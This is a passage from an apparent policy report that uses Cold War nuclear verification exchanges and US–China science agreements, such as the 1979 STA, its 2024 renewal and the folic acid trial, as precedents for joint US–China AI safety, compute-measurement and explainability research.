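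The Soviets gave American seismologists access to a closed region while protecting their weapons. When they resumed testing in February 1987, they had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The seismologists still gained data they had wanted for almost 30 years. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, could show that he was serious about inspections while the Reagan administration was refusing to join his halt to testing.

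The arrangement lasted because other institutions took it up. *Analysis of IRIS data for Soviet nuclear explosions* (Hansen et al., 1989) used data from four modern stations that IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had installed in the Soviet Union.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Moscow summit in 1988 to hold one joint nuclear test in each country. The Americans wanted to show that a method called CORRTEX measured explosive yield better than seismology did. The Soviets preferred seismic stations, which intrude less on a test site.

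For CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. Each pulse bounces off the far end and returns. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse has less distance to travel. If pulses move through the cable at 200 metres per microsecond and one comes back 0.1 microseconds earlier than before, the round trip has become 20 metres shorter, so the shock wave has crushed ten metres of cable. The technicians repeat the measurement many times to plot how fast the shock wave spreads, and in rock of a known type, a faster shock wave means a bigger bomb.

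A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. Engineers therefore used equipment to block these signals, and each side checked the other's instruments. CORRTEX also works only if the host invites the other side to the test, a weakness that engineering cannot remove. Seismic stations can detect unannounced explosions as well.

The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield each time. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

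Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. American and Soviet scientists working together estimated 118 kilotons from four stations within 750 kilometres of the site, as Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) reported in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*. Newspapers reported on-site measurements close to these figures. The two teams used different stations and waves, but their estimates were within 5% of each other. Seismologists took this as evidence that seismology could measure yields much more accurately than its critics had claimed, at least for one large explosion.

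The Soviet Union also published the yields of some past tests, which allowed outsiders to check their formulas. Years of argument about Soviet cheating had depended partly on such facts, which only the Soviets could supply. Ringdal (1989) compared the yields with recordings in Norway and found that equal explosions in two parts of the same Soviet test area differed by 0.13 in magnitude. By the Kazakhstan formula, that would make one look about 50% bigger than the other. A different kind of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, gave more consistent results.

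In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed both methods for large tests. The Senate approved the two treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

### Did the science lead or follow?

Scientific contact between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly followed improvements in political relations. Advocates of scientific contact between rivals often say that it builds trust and so improves relations, but if that were its main effect, the contact would tend to come first.

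| Joint work | Political step before it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange agreement, 1958 | Soviet opening to the West after Stalin's death | Exchanges continued through the Berlin and Cuban crises |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Letters between Eisenhower and Khrushchev | Treaty talks, then deadlock over new data |
| Agreements of 1972 | Nixon–Brezhnev summit | Cuts after Afghanistan and Poland |
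| Seismic stations, 1986 | Soviet halt to testing | Official joint experiment two years later |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Reagan–Gorbachev summit | New rules and ratification in 1990 |

Politicians also decided when to revive the exchanges that Carter and Reagan had cut. A State Department cable in the Reagan Library, *US-USSR General Agreement on Contacts, Exchanges and Cooperation*, records that the National Security Council approved talks on a new agreement, with a programme for 1985 to 1987. The governments used scientists as one way to show that they wanted better relations, but scientists hadn't persuaded them to want this.

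Barth's account of the 1959 technical talks suggests that a common scientific language may not overcome politics. The scientists divided by country, even though they had the same data and many had met before. Barth attributes the 1963 treaty to fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis, after years of fruitless technical talks.

Other scholars give scientists more credit. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists with foreign contacts helped persuade their leaders to restrain nuclear testing and accept inspections. Barth himself later described the seismologists of the 1980s as catalysts of change. The stations in Kazakhstan are the best evidence for this view, because American scientists were working near the Soviet test site before their own government had agreed to such an arrangement. The stations showed that Moscow would accept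 foreign instruments there, which many in Washington had doubted.

But the scientists needed Gorbachev's permission, and he had stopped testing nine months before they signed their agreement. Brezhnev probably wouldn't have let them in. The scientists may have helped Gorbachev go further than he otherwise would have, but they didn't create his wish for an agreement.

Supporters of exchanges can also argue that their effects take decades. In 1958 the first group of Soviet students under the Lacy–Zarubin agreement went to Columbia University. They included Alexander Yakovlev, who became a leading architect of Gorbachev's reforms, and Oleg Kalugin, who was working for the KGB. Nobody can say how much Yakovlev's year in New York shaped his later thinking, and he long remained critical of the United States. Still, anyone who judged exchanges only by the next summit would miss any such influence.

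Scientific work had its clearest effect when both governments already wanted a treaty and a technical doubt stood in the way. By 1988 both wanted one, and the joint tests gave them shared measurements on which to base the new rules. In 1959 they trusted each other much less, and uncertainty in the data gave one side or the other a reason to hold back. Better data might still have made a difference then. Eisenhower wanted a ban, but in April 1959 he fell back on a more limited proposal, partly because his advisers told him that underground tests were too hard to detect. About a decade of research eventually showed that they were wrong.

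## US–China science agreements since 1979 and their fit to AI

The United States has cooperated on science with China for longer than it did with the Soviet Union, and the collaboration has produced far more joint papers. Most of the official work has come under the Science and Technology Agreement (STA), which President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979. American officials say the current version leaves out AI, so it gives joint AI safety research little legal support. But American scientists have worked under the agreement for 47 years with a country that became a competitor during that time.

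### An umbrella with agreements beneath it

The USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* reproduces the original text, which has only 11 articles and commits neither government to any particular project. The agreement allows exchanges of scientists, joint research and joint testing in fields from agriculture to space, and the two sides may add others by agreement.

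The detailed commitments are in the protocols and sub-agreements that accompany the STA. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, estimates that there are about 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 sub-agreements. In these, an agency from each country agrees on the subject, the costs and who owns the results. The National Academies' *China Bound, Revised* (1994) reprints one such accord, on educational exchanges, which the two sides made "subject to" the STA.

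A joint commission of senior officials is supposed to meet once a year to plan the work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy runs the American side and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs the Chinese side.

Several of the original rules of the US–China Science and Technology Agreement (STA) would suit an AI project. Partners may publish their results unless they agree otherwise, and scientists from other countries can join if both sides consent, so a laboratory in Singapore could take part. But all work must follow each country's laws, so the STA can't override export controls.

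Ownership of inventions has caused more trouble. The 1979 text left it to the individual accords, and later versions called for the partners to share it. If an American laboratory brought a battery design to Beijing and Chinese engineers improved it, the two sides would share the improvement under the STA, but Chinese regulations on imported technology assigned improvements to whoever made them. Mark Cohen, the first representative of the US patent office in China, explains on his blog China IPR that the science ministry had negotiated the STA but couldn't overrule the regulations, because they came from China's cabinet.

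The first Trump administration negotiated new ownership rules in 2018 and challenged the Chinese regulations at the World Trade Organization, and China revised those regulations in March 2019. Cohen still sees a weakness in the latest text. The English version makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese translation uses a word for lower-ranking official rules, and he fears that officials could use such rules to restore the old policy.

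Two teams that publish all their work without patenting it could mostly ignore this problem. It would matter more for a device that measures a data centre's computing power, because someone would have to manufacture and sell it.

### The folic acid trial

One of the most useful projects of the STA era concerned neural tube defects, in which a baby's brain or spine doesn't form properly. Doctors knew that large doses of folic acid, a B vitamin, helped women who had previously had an affected pregnancy, but not how well a small daily pill would protect women in general.

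The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University studied nearly 248,000 women in one northern and two southern provinces of China. Between 1993 and 1995, health workers offered women 0.4 milligrams of folic acid a day. Robert Berry and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999.

| Region | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, no folic acid | Defects per 1,000, folic acid around conception |
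|---|---|---|
| North | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| South | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rate was 79% lower in the north and about 40% lower in the south. The researchers did not randomly assign women to the two groups, although people often call the study a trial. Women who took the pills may therefore also have been healthier or better fed. However, the difference in the north was very large, and largest among women who took the pills most regularly.

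Each country contributed something the other lacked. Northern China had an unusually high rate of these defects, so a study there could detect the benefit with far fewer women than one in the United States. The Americans brought experience in tracking birth defects.

*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits joint research on birth defects with helping to prevent "millions" of them. The trial's figures alone don't establish this, since even at the northern rates, preventing one million defects would take about 263 million pregnancies. But the benefit was real, and neither country lost anything when the other learned of the findings.

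### Complaints about reciprocity and technology

Critics of the STA think China has gained much more from it than the United States has. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, called it potentially "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history", according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat from New York, replied that joint research had prevented diseases and reduced pollution.

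The Congressional Research Service reports that about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, compared with 469 American students in China. China has reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus work in Wuhan that the United States had helped fund. These last two examples rightly worry safety researchers, because a partner who withholds virus samples when they are most needed might also withhold the record of an AI failure.

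The complaint about technology rests partly on patents. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from STA projects that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. *Bridging the Divide* (Cohen and Simon, 2024) cites a later search that found 1,020 American patents since 2010 with some US government funding and at least one inventor based in China. The health department helped fund 356 of them and the Pentagon 92. Nobody suggested that the Chinese inventors had broken American law.

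Neither count measures how much China gained. A patent is a public document, so it doesn't show that a secret leaked, and most patents earn little. The 400 patents do support the narrower complaint that American agencies paid for research without making sure American companies could profit from it.

The two governments set up the US–China Clean Energy Research Center in 2009. More than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part over ten years, and officials on both sides praised the results. But the center's purpose included turning research into products, and some American companies complained that it gave Chinese competitors an advantage in electric vehicles. The folic acid trial drew no such complaint because research on a cheap vitamin posed no competitive threat to American industry.

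American agencies also have trouble keeping track of what they share. In April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the State Department whether it had a central system for tracking STA sub-agreements. According to MeriTalk's *House Republicans Seek Review of Federal Science and Technology Agreements*, the department acknowledged having one, but agencies decide for themselves which agreements are significant enough to report. The committee's leaders asked for two independent reviews in June. Congress is partly to blame, because in 2016 it repealed a requirement for a report every two years on how the STA benefited China's economy and armed forces.

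### The lapse and the renewal of 2024

The STA was due to expire in August 2023. Washington wanted changes, so the two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated. It lapsed on 27 August 2024. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, puts the lapse a year earlier. But the later date fits the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), which dates the new term from the day the last extension ended.

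The STA had lapsed before without drawing much attention. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records that it ended in October 2017 and that the two governments revived it retroactively three months later. Congress paid more attention during the 2024 lapse, when the House passed a bill by Barr that would require the administration to send Congress the text of any such agreement at least 15 days before it took effect, according to Ripon Advance's *House passes Barr’s bill to increase oversight of science, tech agreements* (2024).

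The governments signed the renewal on 13 December 2024. It extends the STA for five years from 27 August 2024, so it will expire in August 2029. CSIS describes three main changes, all of which Washington had wanted:

- The STA now covers only work between the two governments and concentrates on the natural sciences. China had seen earlier versions as encouraging cooperation between universities too.
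- Neither government should arbitrarily detain or harass scientists, or stop them from leaving the country, because of their joint work.
- A new annex deals with sharing data openly and reciprocally.

Simon and Wagner (2025) add that the renewal set up a binding way to resolve disputes. An American official quoted by SpaceWar said the renewed agreement also lets either government leave if the other doesn't comply.

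On paper, these changes answer several of the old complaints. Cohen is less impressed than CSIS and calls the result "a narrow and weak bridge", though he prefers it to no agreement. He regrets the loss of protection for private participants, who he thinks are more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. He also points out that the governments still won't exchange information about patents from joint work, so future disputes over who benefited will be just as hard to settle.

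### Could explainability count as basic research?

The State Department says the renewed STA covers only basic research and doesn't "facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". ABC News lists AI among those technologies. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), a Chinese account, also describes AI as excluded.

Some explainability research is basic research as the OECD defines it: work done mainly to gain new knowledge, with no particular use in view. A study of why a language model represents the same idea differently in English and Chinese would qualify, but developing a display that shows an air-defence officer which lines of a report mattered most would not, because the display has an obvious use. The hospital project on Qwen falls in between, since it addresses a general question about explanations through a practical task.

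AI safety research probably would not qualify under the agreement just by being basic. When the White House updated its list of critical and emerging technologies in February 2024, it explicitly included technologies for improving AI safety, trust and security under AI.

A lawyer could still argue that studying a finished Qwen model doesn't *develop* anything. That is a fair reading of the State Department's words, but interpretability findings can help developers improve a model, as Alibaba found in its own experiments with Qwen. Cohen also says American agencies must now get clearance within the government before starting technological cooperation. An official would have to endorse the lawyer's argument, and would get little credit if the project went well.

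The STA now covers only government work, which excludes the university and BAAI, but projects outside the agreement can still go ahead. Most joint AI papers come from university scientists who never needed the STA's permission. This may be why some of the people in *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions* (Xu, Zeng and Wang, 2025) expect the new limits to have little effect on AI. The university does lose the political protection of an official agreement. CSIS suggests that universities could publicly adopt the STA's principles themselves, although this wouldn't protect a professor whom Congress decided to investigate.

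CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory have a better claim to use the STA. Its sub-agreements include some on standards and metrology, the science of measurement, and the two could study whether different laboratories get the same score from the same test of an explanation. They would probably need both governments to state that such work is allowed. The governments can amend the STA whenever both agree, so they needn't wait until 2029. A few weeks before the renewal, Cohen and Simon had argued that a new STA should reflect American priorities in AI, but the negotiators did the opposite.

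### The exchange between nuclear laboratories

American and Chinese scientists have tried working together on verification once before. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began a technical exchange with Chinese institutes that included the designers of China's warheads. They worked on verifying arms control and tracking nuclear material to prevent theft. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting such material at a nuclear institute in Beijing.

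The exchange ended amid accusations of espionage. A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, charged in a May 1999 report that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads. The Cox report also warned that Chinese scientists used visits and conferences to collect secrets.

American intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious judgement a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they couldn't determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from contacts with scientists, published work or its own research. The best-known alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, predated the exchange.

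The American scientist at the centre of that case, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail awaiting trial. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage and dropped 58 of the 59 counts against him after he admitted mishandling secret data. The judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

So the exchange ended without public evidence that it had caused the losses. The accusation was hard to answer because the people best qualified to verify a limit on warheads were the people who designed them. AI has a similar problem, since the engineers who could build a trustworthy meter for AI chips know a lot about making the chips. If a Chinese company stole an American chip design next year, people would readily suspect the joint meter project, even if it had played no part in the theft.

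Cooperation on nuclear security later recovered. The United States worked with China's civilian nuclear agency to build a training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. An AI project might likewise have a better chance of surviving if it avoided working with military laboratories.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added a provision to a spending law that banned NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically allowed it. Congress has renewed the ban in later spending laws, and newer versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies that the work carries no risk of giving China sensitive technology.

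The ban also covered the White House science office, which runs the American side of the STA. The office's staff still took part in official talks with China in May 2011, and Congress's auditors ruled that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

NASA staff initially applied the ban too strictly. In 2013 they turned Chinese citizens away from a conference on distant planets, and some American astronomers threatened to boycott it. Wolf pointed out that his amendment didn't apply to individuals, and NASA let them register.

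The exceptions take time and political effort. China brought back rock from the Moon in 2020. NASA told Congress in 2023 that it wanted to let NASA-funded researchers apply to study the samples, and in 2025 two American universities won approval to borrow some.

Supporters of the amendment can argue that it kept NASA's technology out of Chinese hands. The ban didn't stop China's space programme, which has since built its own space station and landed on the far side of the Moon, but nobody knows how much faster China would have progressed with NASA's help. For AI, how Congress imposed the ban matters as much as its result, because Congress could likewise stop CAISI from testing anything with a Chinese partner by adding one sentence to a spending bill, and could renew that sentence for 15 years without much debate.

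### Comparing the precedents with AI

Supporters of joint research tend to cite the successes, while opponents tend to cite the spying. Both happened, but a precedent is useful for AI only if the conditions that made it succeed or fail also exist in AI research.

| Case | Who controlled the technology? | Could partners separate the shareable part? | How long did the knowledge last? | Could a partner see compliance? | Was there a shared physical measurement? |
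|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear tests, 1988 | Governments | Mostly | Decades | Yes, for large tests | Explosive yield |
| Nuclear locks, 1962 | Governments | The idea, but not the design | Decades | No | No |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Governments | Yes | At least 20 years | Yes | Fit and air pressure |
| Folic acid trial, 1993–1995 | Nobody | Nothing to separate | Still valid | No promise to check | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies |
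| Clean energy centre, 2009 | Companies and laboratories | Often not | Varied by product | Partly | Energy use |
| Measuring AI computing | Mostly companies | Mostly | Methods for years, limits for less | Partly | Chips and electricity |
| Explaining an open-weight model | Anyone can download it | Partly | Months for some findings | No | Not yet |

The 1988 nuclear tests are the best precedent for verification research. Both sides wanted to check a number, the yield of an explosion, without revealing how the bomb worked. A data centre also has quantities that an inspector can measure. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of their capacity for 90 days, they perform

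10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

American and Chinese engineers could each estimate this from the electricity supply and from a meter on the chips, then check whether the results agreed, much as scientists in 1988 compared measurements from cables and seismometers.

The resemblance is only partial. Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments owned the test sites they opened to each other, whereas an American president would need a law or the companies' consent to let Chinese engineers into a private data centre. The kiloton also stayed the same between 1963 and 1990, while developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halved every year, then three years after two governments agreed on a limit, a developer could build the kind of model it was meant to prevent with an eighth of the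 computing. The meter would still work, but the governments would have to keep revising the limit. Electricity readings also don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Explainability research has more in common with the folic acid trial. Both teams can use material that isn't secret and publish everything, and each can study people or texts the other can't easily reach. The American team in the hospital project needs Chinese letters and doctors for roughly the same reason the American researchers in the folic acid trial needed to study pregnancies in northern China.

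A vitamin, though, affects the body in much the same way from one decade to the next, whereas a dictionary of features describes a single model that its developer may replace within a year. Leaks are therefore less damaging, since what a rival learns about a model soon loses value, but a four-year project could end with a careful account of a model nobody uses. Joint teams would do better to test whether a *method* works on successive models.

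They would also have no measure as clear as a count of birth defects. The closest substitute is the test with hidden habits, in which the team that planted the habits can check the other team's answers, much as seismologists could check their formulas against published Soviet yields. A planted habit may be easier to find than one a model picked up naturally, so a good score wouldn't prove that the method works on ordinary faults.

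Opponents of explainability research should cite the clean energy centre as a precedent rather than the nuclear spying cases. Interpretability tools can make a commercial model more useful, and a competitor could complain about that, as American companies did about electric cars. The risk of such complaints is lower if the teams study a fault that customers barely notice, such as when a model's output omits that a doctor's remark influenced it, and higher if they try to repair the model.

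Apollo–Soyuz is a famous example of rivals working together, but it fits neither AI safety nor explainability research well. The engineers had one task with a clear end, and everyone could see the two spacecraft join. Safety researchers would have to keep working as the models changed, and no single event would show that they had succeeded. The mission's shared docking system is still a good example of how partners can limit what they reveal to each other.

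The nuclear locks are a precedent for sharing a safeguard with a rival, but not for researching one together. If an American company published a way to contain AI agents, it couldn't check whether Chinese developers used it. The US government couldn't inspect Soviet warheads either, but still thought the idea of the locks was worth sharing.
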